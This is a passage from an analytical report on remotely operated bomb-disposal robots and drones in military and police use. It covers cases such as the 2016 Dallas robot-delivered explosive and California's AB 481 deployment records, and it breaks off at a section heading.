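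*Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, shows that one of the robots firing disruptors was a Spot, which shot high-energy projectiles and jets of fluid. Boston Dynamics' ban on arming the robot evidently doesn't cover a tool that fires projectiles at bombs, so whether the tool counts as a weapon under the ban depends on what the operator points it at.

The same trial included drones with software that identifies threats and monitors the safety cordon. Mistakes in monitoring the cordon could be lethal even though the drone never touches the bomb, because the technician relies on the cordon when firing and the software might miss someone who has gone back inside. A trial of this software should therefore report how many people it missed.

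L3Harris showed Dstl another approach in November 2024, a T7 with two arms, one strong and one dexterous. L3Harris (2025) suggests that an operator could use them to unzip a backpack or unscrew the end-cap of a pipe bomb, jobs that otherwise need a person's two hands. The operator still commands each movement through the haptic controller. The company claims this control system cuts workload and task time by 20 per cent, citing a study with the US Army Research Lab and "further experimental data". It doesn't say how many operators took part or what they were using for comparison, so the figure is mainly a marketing claim.

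More recently, Dstl has tested software that finds explosives. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, published by the British government in April 2026, describes a trial of several weeks in which engineers scattered dozens of replica mines and munitions over varied ground in Essex. Small drones collected sensor data, and Army operators used AI tools to locate and identify the items. Engineers could quickly retrain the software to recognise new threats. The government called the trial a success but gave no detection rate. Soldiers crossing a field most need to know how many mines the software missed, and someone would have to measure that again after each retraining.

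American trials cover similar ground:

- At Fort Irwin, California, two Army bomb technicians assessed a prototype X-ray scanner that uses artificial intelligence, as Ham (2025) reports in *US Army EOD techs evaluate X-ray prototype during Project Convergence Capstone*.
- In February 2026 an Air Force team in Florida sent a drone and a tracked robot to a simulated casualty site. The drone arrived before the robot had covered half the distance, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force tests backpack drones to accelerate bomb disposal missions*.
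- In April 2026 Army researchers demonstrated hazard-detection software on several vehicles and a robot dog, described in U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*.

The X-ray scanner deserves the closest attention because software that points out a battery or a detonator in the image could influence where technicians aim the disruptor. The Florida test is unusual in making a real comparison, but it measured only how quickly the machines got a camera to the scene. A drone overhead cannot pick up a package or look under a car.

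The US Army is also trying to automate combat breaching, the opening of a lane through mines and obstacles so that troops can advance. *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026) announced the companies in July. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes how soldiers at Fort Bragg set off a line charge, a long explosive hose that clears a path, in August. The immediate target in both police and combat breaching is an object, but in combat, armed people usually guard the obstacle and nobody evacuates the area first.

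Bomb technicians and manufacturers also meet at the National Robot Rodeo, a competition that the United States Bomb Technician Association hosts. At the August 2026 event in New York State, ten teams worked through realistic scenarios with equipment from 41 companies. NSWC Indian Head Division (2026), the US Navy centre that helps design the event, says that operators' feedback there influences what the armed services buy. Its account includes no scores or records of robots breaking down.

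### Iraq and Afghanistan

Roadside bombs made robots routine for American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Specialist teams had tracked machines such as the PackBot and the heavier Talon, which could handle a device as well as inspect it. An ordinary patrol that saw something suspicious had to wait for one of those teams or investigate on its own. The MARCbot gave patrols a cheap way to inspect suspicious objects from a distance. It reputedly cost $19,000, weighed 32 pounds and looked like a toy truck with a camera on a mast. One soldier could drive it from up to 300 metres away. The Army eventually had more than 1,000. British forces bought a small robot called the Dragon Runner, which can dig around an object, cut wires and place a small charge, according to the British Army's *Engineering Equipment*.

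The MARCbot was meant only for observation, but the writer P. W. Singer reported that one American unit strapped Claymore mines, which spray steel balls in one direction, to its MARCbots. If the soldiers suspected an ambush, they sent a robot ahead, and if its camera showed an insurgent, they detonated the mine. Singer called the MARCbot the first ground robot to draw blood in Iraq.

A soldier chose the target and gave the command, so a human was fully in the loop. But the target was now a person, whom the operator identified through the camera of a robot built to check rubbish for bombs. Singer's account doesn't establish how often the unit did this, whom the mines killed or whether the soldiers ever targeted the wrong person. Improvised weapons leave few records, and a unit that had made such a mistake would have had little reason to publicise it.

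The US Army also deliberately built an armed robot, SWORDS, a Talon with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. There is no public record of any firing in combat, and commanders reportedly kept them in fixed positions. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground-force equipment, said a gun had moved when nobody intended it to. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, replied that the unintended movements had happened during testing, before the robots went to Iraq, and that engineers had fixed the causes.

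The weapon that went through years of safety testing apparently never fired, but soldiers reportedly did use the armed MARCbot they had assembled in the field.

### Why a gun met more resistance than a disruptor

Hardly anyone objected to bomb disposal robots, but SWORDS, which carried a gun, made commanders and the public uneasy. Autonomy can't explain the difference, because a person fired both the bomb disposal robots' disruptors and the gun on SWORDS.

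Part of the explanation is that a malfunction in an armed robot is more likely to endanger people. If a bomb disposal robot's arm jerks unexpectedly, the bomb may explode, but the squad has already moved people back. A machine gun that swings round unexpectedly may point at the soldiers walking beside it. Clearing the area doesn't solve the problem, since an armed robot is useful only where there are people.

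The operator's task is also different when the robot is used against a person instead of a bomb. Some bombs have timers or traps, but a technician can often study the image, ask a colleague and send the robot back for another look. A person may put down a rifle, pick up a child or try to surrender in the half second before the picture reaches the screen. An infantryman nearby would at least hear a shout, though he could misread these actions too.

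The two machines also differ in whom they endanger. A bomb disposal robot does a job that somebody would otherwise do by hand at appalling risk, and its target is an object. A robot with a gun protects its operator by shifting danger to whoever is in front of it, and it may tempt a commander to attack where he would have hesitated to send soldiers. Supporters can answer that an operator who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot first and can wait and look again. That is a serious argument, but the three robots apparently never fired, so their deployment didn't test it.

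### Ukraine

The long war in Ukraine has weakened any remaining reluctance to use armed ground robots. Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality* reports that manufacturers had exhibited armed ground vehicles since the turn of the century, but that the war put them on the battlefield. The same forces also use ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and clear mines, so the term "ground robot" indicates very little about how much force is involved.

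Mine clearance is closest to ordinary bomb disposal because the target is an object. An operator at a safe distance drives a heavy machine that beats or churns the soil until the mines explode or break apart. On farmland behind the lines, operators can keep people away, but near the front they may work within range of enemy soldiers and drones.

Other operations use the robot itself as a bomb. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without sending any infantry forward. By the brigade's account, its operators first attacked the position with flying drones and a ground robot carrying explosives, which blew up at the entrance to a dugout. When a second robot approached, the soldiers inside signalled with a cardboard sign that they wanted to surrender. The operators did not attack, and a drone guided the prisoners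 towards Ukrainian lines.

People controlled these machines through cameras and radio links. The brigade attacked the dugout because soldiers were inside, so this was force against people. It was also one of the few reported cases of an operator recognising a surrender through a camera. That was possible because someone had cardboard, something to write with and enough light, and because the second robot had not yet exploded.

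The story came from the unit that carried out the attack, as most such stories do. Ukrainian units benefit from publishing them because they encourage donors and may persuade other Russian soldiers to surrender. A brigade would be much less likely to release video of an operator who noticed the sign too late, or of a robot that lost its signal in a ditch. The capture shows that soldiers can surrender to remotely operated machines, but it doesn't show how often they try and fail.

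### Gaza

Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used remote-controlled vehicles to cause far greater destruction. Press and witness reports since 2024 describe soldiers filling old M113 armoured personnel carriers with explosives, often several tonnes, driving them by remote control into built-up areas and detonating them among buildings. Residents call the vehicles "explosive robots". The reports multiplied during Israel's assault on Gaza City in August and September 2025.

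The M113 is a tracked troop carrier from the 1960s, and turning one into a remotely driven bomb requires no artificial intelligence. According to these accounts, soldiers controlled both the driving and the detonation. The nominal targets were buildings, tunnels and suspected booby traps. The Israeli military has said that it attacks sites armed groups use and that it warned civilians to leave. Palestinian residents and the Geneva-based group Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor have described the vehicles destroying blocks of homes in areas where people were still living.

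Outsiders have found it hard to establish who was inside or near a particular building. Hundreds of thousands of people remained in Gaza City when the assault began, and some couldn't leave or had nowhere safer to go. Israel did not allow foreign journalists to enter Gaza independently. After a blast that size, investigators may also struggle to tell a vehicle bomb from an air strike, so it remains uncertain how many vehicles were used and how many people they killed.

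Even if the military released the footage from the driver's camera, it would show very little about whether a building was empty. The camera faces the road, and the people most at risk are behind walls and on the floors above. Someone has to establish that the building is empty before the vehicle sets off, using checked surveillance, warnings and reports. The soldier at the controls may be unable to check any of this information.

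## Police case reports: when a robot was used against a person

American police had used a bomb disposal robot against a person at least once before Dallas. A spokesman for Pedsco, a Canadian robot maker, told The Intercept that in 1993 police in Prince George's County, Maryland, used a robot's disruptor, a water cannon, to disarm a suspect hiding in a closet. The spokesman thought dealing remotely with an armed person "would not be that much different" from dealing with a bomb, "except that IEDs don't move".

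Five American standoffs between 2016 and 2026 are documented well enough to show who made which decisions. Such cases prove that a robot can be used in a particular way, and they often show who had authority over its use. They do not show how often police use robots this way, because reporters pick out unusual cases. They also cannot show whether waiting or using another tool would have led to a better outcome. Most of the details come from the police departments involved.

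### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, protesters gathered in downtown Dallas after police officers in Louisiana and Minnesota killed two black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. At 8:58 p.m., Micah Xavier Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, began shooting at police officers. He killed five. Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* reports that nine officers and two civilians were wounded.

During the attack Johnson shot his way into El Centro, a community college, where officers pinned him down on the second floor. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a journalist's book about the night, follows Jeremy Borchardt, one of the SWAT officers who went in after him. Borchardt was a lead breacher, and the department allowed him to keep explosives in a locked crate in his vehicle. So the team had explosives within reach and people who knew how to use them on doors.

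After a gun battle of about 45 minutes, the police tried to persuade Johnson to come out. He told them he was angry about police shootings of black men and wanted to kill white people, especially officers, and he indicated that there might be explosives in the building. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports two hours of negotiation, while Police1 describes a four-hour standoff. Both could be right if the four hours include the shooting and the waiting.

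The police chief, David Brown, then told his SWAT team to find a creative way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. He left to brief the public, and when he came back the team had a plan, which he said had taken 15 or 20 minutes to come up with. According to the Dallas Observer, he told CNN that getting a sniper into position would have exposed more officers. A year earlier, the same department had used a sniper against a man who said his van was rigged with explosives. MPR News' *Dallas police chief* (2015) reported that the sniper disabled the van's engine and later shot the man through the windshield. The police then sent the bomb robot to confirm that he was dead.

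Brown asked how much explosive the team meant to use in the new plan and told them, "Don't bring the building down." DW reported that he called this "the extent of my guidance".

The team fixed a charge to the extension of the robot's arm. According to the police statement in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), the charge consisted of C4, a military plastic explosive, and detonating cord, and weighed about a pound in all. In that statement, issued on 9 July, the department identified the robot as a Remotec F-5. Two days later it corrected this to an Andros Mark V-A1, which Brown said the city had bought in 2008 for $151,000. An operator drives either model, so the correction does not affect who was in control.

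The robot hummed audibly as it approached, but Brown says in his memoir, as quoted by InsideHook, that Johnson didn't react because the negotiator had him "utterly distracted". Police had announced that negotiations had failed. This was true in the sense that mattered most to them, since Johnson hadn't surrendered, but the negotiator was still talking to him, and the conversation kept his attention off the bomb. Many people will find that justified against a man who had just killed five officers. It may still do harm in other standoffs, because a suspect who remembers Dallas has reason to be afraid when a negotiator keeps talking and a robot approaches, even if the robot is only bringing a telephone.

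The explosion killed Johnson at about 2:30 a.m. The robot still worked afterwards. Two students who were afraid to come out during the shooting had hidden in the college overnight, and police led them out in the morning. They were in the building when the charge went off, so Brown's one instruction about the explosive mattered a great deal for their safety, whether or not he knew they were there.

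### Who decided what in Dallas

Brown decided to kill Johnson. "I approved it," he said on television that Sunday, adding that he would do it again in the same circumstances (The Washington Times, 2016). The SWAT officers had already worked out the method, and the operator drove the robot to Johnson. Brown said two officers used the explosive and eleven fired guns. No published account suggests that software chose the target, the route or the moment of detonation. Popular Science could not establish whether the operator used a radio link or a cable (*Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect*). The type of link affects whether anyone could have interfered with the robot, but not who made the decision.

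In the terms used earlier, people were in the loop for every action that mattered. Whether they had meaningful control is harder to judge, because it depends on what they knew. They knew more than police usually do. Johnson had told them what he wanted and exchanged fire with them, and nobody could have mistaken him for a bystander. Brown considered him "clear of mind" and determined to hurt more officers, but nobody could know whether he would have given up by noon.

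The obvious alternative was to wait, since Johnson was cornered. But he was armed and had hinted at explosives, and officers would have had to stay where he could harm them for as long as the standoff lasted. Mayor Mike Rawlings argued that Johnson had made the choice himself by refusing to come out. The negotiation transcripts would help outsiders judge this, but officials withheld them along with ballistic reports, according to KUT.

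It's also unclear how new the idea was. A source at the federal agency that handles firearms and explosives told ABC News that police had practised the method but never used it in the field. Brown's own team may well have improvised, as he said, but a plan made in 20 minutes is less surprising if police had already practised the method.

The formal review took about 18 months. A Dallas County grand jury, which examines all police shootings there, declined to bring charges in January 2018, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides only whether to charge someone with a crime, so its decision did not settle how courts should treat such deadly force in general or whether the police should have waited. Thompson had earlier pieced together an account from interviews, photographs, public documents and archived audio, which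 the Columbia Journalism Review called the only behind-the-scenes look at how the SWAT team killed Johnson.

The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* reported that the experts it consulted knew of no earlier case in which American police had killed someone with a robot. They spoke within a day of the explosion, so their statements support calling Dallas the first known case, but not calling it the only one. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff, told the newspaper that the use was reasonable and that departments now needed guidelines for it, an issue San Francisco's supervisors later voted on. Brown said that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him, but people still dispute whether the means of killing matters morally.

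### Dixmont, June 2018

Two years later, the Maine State Police used a robot to deliver an explosive to an occupied house, saying they aimed to knock down a wall. The Bangor Daily News (2018), which obtained police reports from the man's lawyer, gives the fullest account.

Michael Grendell, 61, had been behaving strangely for months when he shot at Lee Bell, his neighbour and close friend, on the evening of 27 June, hitting Bell's truck and house. Bell waited until the next day to call the police because he feared that officers would shoot Grendell. He told them he thought his friend was having a mental health crisis. Troopers told Grendell over a loudspeaker to come out. He appeared in his underwear, asked whether they were the "real police", and went back inside.

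Negotiators spent hours trying to reach Grendell. Whenever one of them spoke, he set off the alarm on his truck, and a trooper wrote that this sounded like taunting. Grendell later told a cousin that he had been signalling for help. If the officers misread the alarm, they did so after hearing it directly, so a person's behaviour can be hard to interpret from outside a building even without relying on a camera.

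At 5:15 the next morning, officers in an armoured vehicle pushed a pole through a window to get a better view. Grendell fired at the vehicle and kept firing occasionally for about four hours. By then nobody could tell where in the house the shots were coming from. At around 8:20 the tactical team learned of the new plan for a robot to carry a charge to the house and bring down a wall so that the police could see Grendell.

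The police nominally used force against an object, but they wanted the wall removed because they didn't know where Grendell was, so they couldn't know that he wasn't behind it. Police in Greensboro had the same problem with a door, but they didn't use a bomb big enough to bring down a house. The Maine officers decided to try to place the charge inside "in order to minimize danger to personnel", as Major Christopher Grotton wrote. This shifted danger from the officers outside to the one person they knew was indoors.

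The operator drove the robot, with the charge in its claw, to a window. Police had already decided to detonate the charge even if Grendell disabled the robot, which he did with a gunshot. Sergeant Christopher Harriman then set off the explosive at 9:20. The blast destroyed the ground floor, and the floor above fell onto the foundation slab. Grendell's lawyer, David Bate, said the gunshot had saved his client's life by stopping the robot from getting any closer. Bate was arguing his client's case, but the police reports confirm that police intended to place the charge inside the house.

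Grendell came out of the wreckage holding a baseball bat. He dropped it and picked up a rifle that the blast had apparently thrown clear. A sergeant reported that Grendell worked the rifle's action as if trying to load it. Officers repeatedly told him to put it down, and when he didn't, they shot him in the face and torso. He survived and spent two months in hospital.

Setting off the charge was clearly close to a decision to use lethal force, though nobody has shown that the police meant it to kill. It left a man who had just been under a collapsing house in a yard with loose weapons, facing officers who expected him to follow spoken orders. He may not have understood or even heard them. The state police seem to have regarded the blast as deadly force, since they placed Harriman and two troopers on leave under the protocol for officers who use it.

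Colonel John Cote, who led the state police, called the explosives a last resort and said that Grendell's shooting had forced police to use them. Other homes were within walking distance, and officers had told the neighbours to leave or take shelter. None of Grendell's bullets hit an officer. Cote declined to name the type of explosive and didn't explain how the police had chosen the plan or whether they expected the house to fall. The Maine attorney general's office was reviewing the use of force that August. In such reviews, the office decides whether force was legally justified but doesn't consider whether police could have avoided it. It had not found any police shooting unjustified since it took over these cases in 1990.

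Grendell sued in September 2019. His lawyers alleged that the police had packed the device with too much explosive (Bangor Daily News, 2019). They also alleged that Maine had asked for help from a New Hampshire tactical team, some of whose members had training in mental health crises, and that the team was less than 15 minutes away when the device went off. If so, the police had a specific reason to wait. The case settled in November 2020 without a court ruling on either claim. Grendell received $400,000, the most that Maine law allows a plaintiff to recover from a government body or its employees (Bangor Daily News, 2022). He had earlier pleaded no contest to reckless conduct and criminal threatening with a dangerous weapon, and prosecutors had dropped a charge of attempted murder.

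The size of the settlement suggests that the state doubted it would win before a jury, but a payment capped by statute is a poor measure of how strong a case was.

### Lubbock, September 2024

In Lubbock, Texas, police used gas and then the weight of a robot against Felix Delarosa, 39. Officers had gone to a Days Inn to arrest him for tampering with his electronic monitor while on parole. According to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024), he locked himself in his room and fired several shots at them, nearly hitting one. A police sniper shot and wounded him. Because he still had a gun, police sent in a robot borrowed from the regional bomb squad, KFYO reported.

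Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot. The operator shook the sheet off and released tear gas into the room, and several minutes later Delarosa crawled out through the broken window. The operator then drove the robot on top of him, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. SWAT officers moved in and took him to an ambulance. The standoff had lasted just under two hours.

Reporters treated the incident as funny. An officer with a controller outsmarted the suspect, although The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* credits the robot. KFI AM 640 describes the robot dodging bullets, but if Delarosa did shoot at it, he more likely missed. The accounts also differ on details such as whether he threw the sheet from the door or the window, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

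An officer drove the robot onto a man who had a gunshot wound and had just spent several minutes in tear gas, which is easy to miss in the comic treatment of the incident. If the Lubbock robot was as heavy as an Andros, it could have broken his ribs or stopped him breathing. An officer who pins someone by hand can feel the person struggle and ease off, but a robot's operator has a camera, which may well point over the top of the person under the tracks. The police can reasonably answer that Delarosa had fired at officers and could have had the gun with him, and that using the robot spared anyone from having to approach him to find out. But squads buy these robots to handle packages, and the standard tests of towing, stair-climbing and grip strength don't measure how safely a robot can hold a person down.

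Delarosa's crawl through the window left much less time for consultation than a planned release of gas would, so the operator may have decided alone, in seconds, to use the robot as a restraint. Published accounts say the operator drove the robot but don't name anyone who ordered it.

In 2011, police in Tennessee strapped tear gas to a robot, sent it into a house and accidentally started a fire, the Bangor Daily News recalled in its Dixmont coverage. Some reports don't make clear whether a robot delivered the gas. In 2021, a gunman killed a SWAT commander in Levelland, near Lubbock. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that police used robots to enter the house and "then deployed gas", which drew the man out. The robots may have carried the gas, which would make this a use of force by robot, or officers may have fired canisters through a window after a robot had looked around.

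### Barnstable, March 2024

The Hyannis standoff mentioned earlier, in which a robot dog "stunned" an armed man, took place in the town of Barnstable, Massachusetts, on 6 March 2024. Police Magazine's *Massachusetts State Police Robot Shot During Barricade Incident* (2024) gives the state police account in enough detail to show what the operator knew at each stage.

Trooper John Ragosa drove the Spot, nicknamed Roscoe, through the top two floors of the house and found nobody. In the basement, he had checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with a rifle and knocked the robot over. Ragosa used Spot's self-righting function, then walked the robot up the stairs behind the man, who seemed surprised to see it. The man knocked it down again and raised the rifle towards it, and then the video stopped.

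At that moment Ragosa knew only that the link was dead. He could guess that the gunman had disabled the robot, but a robot can also lose its signal on a basement staircase. Troopers learned only later that the man had shot it three times. The man also fired at a PackBot outside a sliding door, but missed and hit a swimming pool in the back garden. SWAT officers put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon afterwards.

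Self-righting was the one software function that changed the course of events. Without it, Spot would have stayed on the basement floor and the man would have gone upstairs unaccompanied. Ragosa decided to have the robot follow him. This kept a camera on an armed man, but it may also have provoked him, because he hit the robot a second time and fired when he noticed it behind him. The robot carried no weapon and, by the police account, never touched him except when he hit it, but it did more than observe, because it got up after a blow and followed him up the stairs.

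In a statement carried by WHDH, the state police said that sending the robot had avoided sending officers in "at that stage of response" and "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire. This is plausible, since the man appeared with a rifle a few feet from where an officer would otherwise have been standing. But people may be more willing to shoot at a robot than at an officer because a robot won't shoot back, and their bullets can land beyond it, as the one in the swimming pool did. A squad that expects its robot to draw fire needs to clear the area behind it.

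### Sacramento County, June 2026

Sacramento County deputies used a drone to disarm Austin Carter, 30, a wanted parolee with a history of violent offences. They had followed him to a house, where he stopped answering negotiators. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* reports that Deputy Tom Lee flew a small drone through the building and found Carter in a dark corner of the garage, unresponsive but gripping a large knife. The deputies suspected an ambush. They taped a magnet of the kind used in vehicle recovery to the underside of a drone, and Lee flew it back in until the magnet caught the knife and pulled it out of Carter's hand.

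The sheriff's office called its use of a drone-mounted magnet to take Carter's knife a nationwide first. Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* describes the office's video, which is set to the *Mission: Impossible* theme and shows a man who appears to be unconscious. A department that promotes its footage this way is unlikely to publish failed attempts. If the magnet had slipped, or Carter had woken with the drone inches from his hand, the knife or the propellers could have cut him.

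The target was an object, but Carter was holding it, so the usual precaution of clearing people away from the target wasn't possible. He let go during the attempt without reacting, and the deputies concluded that he had an altered level of consciousness and wasn't lying in wait. They hadn't been able to tell this from the cameras, because from outside the garage a motionless man who needs medical help looks much like one waiting to attack.

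The remote part of the operation worked well, but the decision to use a police dog was questionable. The deputies had just established that Carter was barely conscious. They sent in a robot dog to clear debris and then a police dog to seize him, and he needed treatment for a minor bite. They may have worried about a second weapon, and a mistake about that in a cluttered garage could have been dangerous.

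### The five cases side by side

Software did not pick out a person or decide to use force in any of these standoffs. The cases are therefore evidence about how people make decisions through machines, and very little can be learned from them about how police robots would behave with more autonomy.

In every case except Barnstable, police also used equipment for a job that nobody had bought it to do, and they worked out how during the standoff. The manuals don't prepare officers for this. The Dallas team needed about 20 minutes for its plan. In Dixmont, the explosion came an hour after the tactical team heard of the plan. Improvised plans can be good, as the magnet shows, but a commander who approves one has no record of earlier attempts to consult. Brown asked how much explosive his team would use and got a result close to what he intended, while the officers in Maine expected to lose only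 a wall and the blast did more damage than that.

| Case | Target of the force | People nearby | Who authorised it | What was automated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | A person | Police; two students hiding in the building | The police chief | No known part of the decision or the driving | Johnson killed; grand jury brought no charges |
| Dixmont, 2018 | A wall of an occupied house | Grendell inside; police outside; neighbours told to leave or shelter | State police; individual not publicly identified | No known part of the decision or the driving | House collapsed; police shot Grendell, who survived; $400,000 settlement |
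| Lubbock, 2024 | A person, with gas and then the robot's weight | SWAT officers outside the room | Not publicly identified; the operator may have chosen to drive onto him | No known part of the decision or the driving | Arrest; hospital treatment, including for the earlier gunshot wound |
| Barnstable, 2024 | None by the robot; officers later used gas on the man | People allegedly held at knifepoint; police outside | Troopers chose to send robots; the operator chose to follow the man | Balance and getting up after a fall | Robot disabled by three shots; surrender |
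| Sacramento County, 2026 | A knife in a person's hand | Carter himself; deputies outside the garage | Not publicly identified; the drone team devised the plan | No known part of the decision to take the knife | Knife removed; minor bite from a police dog; arrest |

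## Deployment records: how often police robots are used and for what

Standoffs like the one in Dallas become public because something unusual happened. On most deployments, officers using a robot presumably find an empty room or a harmless bag, and in most of the United States nobody outside the department hears about it. California is an exception because a 2021 state law, AB 481, requires police agencies to publish a yearly report on equipment that the law classes as military, including remotely piloted ground vehicles, even small ones. For each type of equipment, the agency must report how many it owns, the cost, how and why officers used it, and any complaints, audit results or policy violations.

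Police deployment reports cover routine uses as well as dramatic ones, so they show ordinary practice better than press stories do. But each agency reports on itself and largely decides what counts as a use.

### San Francisco's seven uses

The San Francisco Police Department had 17 ground robots in 2025. According to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used small throwable robots, called ThrowBots, seven times to locate suspects during high-risk tactical operations and searches under warrant, and used all the other robots only in training. The department reported no injuries to bystanders, suspects or officers, no complaints and no violations. It put the cost of maintaining all 17 robots at $1,445 a year. The public seems to have had little interest, as nobody offered feedback at either of the two community meetings, according to the department's *AB481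 Annual Report 2025*, a slide presentation for the city's Police Commission.

The department also holds two disruptors that attach to a robot, but it lists them under explosive breaching equipment, so someone who read only the page on robots wouldn't know about them. The department mentions no use of a disruptor at a real incident. Maryland police once used one on a person, though, so it would help to list robots and the tools they can carry on the same page.

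By "no injuries", the department may mean that the robots didn't hurt anyone, or that nobody was hurt at the incidents where officers used them. In the same report, the department also says that suspects suffered non-life-threatening injuries at incidents where officers used chemical agents, and that police killed a suspect with a rifle. It doesn't identify these incidents, so a reader can't tell whether a ThrowBot was at any of them. If officers fatally shot someone with a rifle because of what a robot's operator had reported, the death would appear under rifles, and the department could still truthfully report "no injuries" for robots in the narrower sense.

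The sentence about injuries also appears almost word for word under armoured vehicles, command vehicles, breaching tools and loudspeakers, which suggests it is a stock phrase. Some of the text may be older than the year it describes, since the 2025 report states under firearms that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024".

### San Diego and Los Angeles County

San Diego's police had about a third as many robots but reported five times as many uses. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Military Equipment Report 2025* (2026) lists six small tracked robots, which officers used 36 times, excluding training, always to clear buildings of armed or possibly armed suspects during SWAT operations. The department received nearly 430,000 calls for service in the same year, so officers rarely used robots even there.

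San Francisco used its armoured vehicles about 42 times and San Diego about 48, which suggests similar numbers of high-risk operations. If each robot use was a separate operation, San Diego used robots in about three operations for every four armoured-vehicle outings, and San Francisco in about one for every six. San Francisco's officers may prefer drones, which they flew about 1,122 times between January and August, although that figure includes patrol and training. The departments may also count uses differently.

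AB 481 does not define "use", as the ACLU of Northern California and the American Friends Service Committee point out in *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025). The two campaigning organisations found that some agencies count a weapon as used only when an officer fires it, while others also count pointing or displaying it. Departments could also differ over whether to count a robot that a team brings to the scene but leaves in the van, and whether two robots thrown into the same house count as one use or two. The organisations want more disclosure and describe some agencies' reporting as "deceptive", but they are right that the law leaves "use" undefined, whether or not that charge is fair.

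The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department defines a use as a robot performing a function that assists the mission, which would cover looking into an empty room. However, its *2025 Annual Military Equipment Report* (2026) contains no count of robot uses. The department says it is still introducing a new tracking system and that comprehensive data is "not yet available". Since 2019 it has published drone reports with the date, purpose and result of each use, which shows that such records can be kept for this kind of work. It has also issued a directive, *Military Equipment Use and Reporting Procedures*, on how staff should report field use, and later reports may include the missing count.

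The county's inventory lists 14 ground robots, including a Spot, two machines that can deliver chemical agents and one that breaches doors. The department therefore bought the ability to deliver gas by robot in advance, so officers did not have to improvise it. One flaw in the inventory is that it prices the Spot at $8,000, a small fraction of what the robot normally costs. The department reported no public complaints and no policy violations in 2025, but it conducted no internal audits that might have found violations.

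A zero in a smaller agency's records can be misleading. The Cypress Police Department's *Military Equipment Policy AB 481* lists no deployments of military equipment in the city in 2025, but Cypress shares a SWAT team with four other cities, and its officers may have used equipment in those cities. Pasadena police did not deploy their only tactical robot while it was under repair, Pasadena Now reported. Santa Ana's police failed to publish their reports for 2023 and 2024, which a commander admitted was a mistake at a community meeting, according to LAist.

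### The Los Angeles police's four-legged robot

The best public deployment record covers one robot, the Los Angeles Police Department's Spot. The City Council approved its acquisition in 2023 and asked for quarterly reports on its use, later changed to twice-yearly ones. The department's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes four deployments between July 2024 and June 2025.

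In September 2024, after a police shooting in North Hollywood, the SWAT team used the robot to search an overgrown yard and several rooms for more suspects. It opened one door, but then its gripper camera malfunctioned and the team couldn't get the robot through another door. Officers finished the search with a police dog and found nobody. In December the robot searched a flat in Hollywood for a man wanted for assault with a sword. Its thermal camera detected a possible heat source under a pile of belongings in a closet, and the suspect came out during the search.

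In February 2025 the team sent the robot to find out whether a suspect was in a shed. The operator saw on the video that the suspect came out holding a pistol, and the robot kept him in view until he fled. Officers arrested him later. The operator hadn't recorded the incident through the robot, and the department relied on the operator's body-worn camera instead. That camera may show his screen badly or not at all, which would make it hard to check what he could see when he identified the pistol. In the last deployment, in March, the robot checked a cluttered route through a building after officers had arrested an armed man, so that they could finish searching it.

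The department also names the incident commander and the senior officer who agreed to the deployments, and explains why the team chose this robot over a tracked one or a drone. This detail is far more useful than a yearly total. But the SWAT team inspected its own programme and concluded that all four deployments had followed the rules.

The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the Los Angeles police's general reports under AB 481 failed to detail when, why and how officers had used military equipment. According to Davis Vanguard, the controller later said that the next annual report again failed to comply fully.

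| Agency and period | Ground robots | Uses outside training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, 2025 | 17 | 7 | Locating suspects in tactical operations and searches |
| San Diego police, 2025 | 6 | 36 | Clearing buildings in SWAT operations |
| Los Angeles County sheriff, 2025 | 14 | No figure published | No figure published |
| Los Angeles police, July 2024 to June 2025 | Four-legged robot only | 4 | Searching buildings and grounds; finding suspects |

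### National numbers

National figures, such as the 2011 list of bomb squad robots, mostly count machines, not deployments. Some police robots came from the armed forces through the 1033 program, under which the Pentagon passes surplus equipment to police. After the Dallas killing, researchers at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone counted several hundred ground robots in the program's transfer records. These records show which agency received a robot, but not whether anyone ever took it to a call. The Los Angeles County sheriff's department got a mine-resistant vehicle free through the program but gives a purchase price for each of its robots.

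National information on bomb calls is better. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives collects reports from bomb squads and other agencies, and its yearly totals have generally exceeded 10,000 explosives-related incidents. These include suspicious packages, bomb threats and recovered explosives as well as explosions. The totals don't separate calls where a robot went forward from calls where a technician did, so nobody can use them to count robot deployments.

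San Francisco's police used their larger robots only in training, which is puzzling given the number of bomb calls nationally. The bomb squad may have handled every call without them, or the department may not count a robot's inspection of a harmless bag as a use.

### What seven uses without an injury can show

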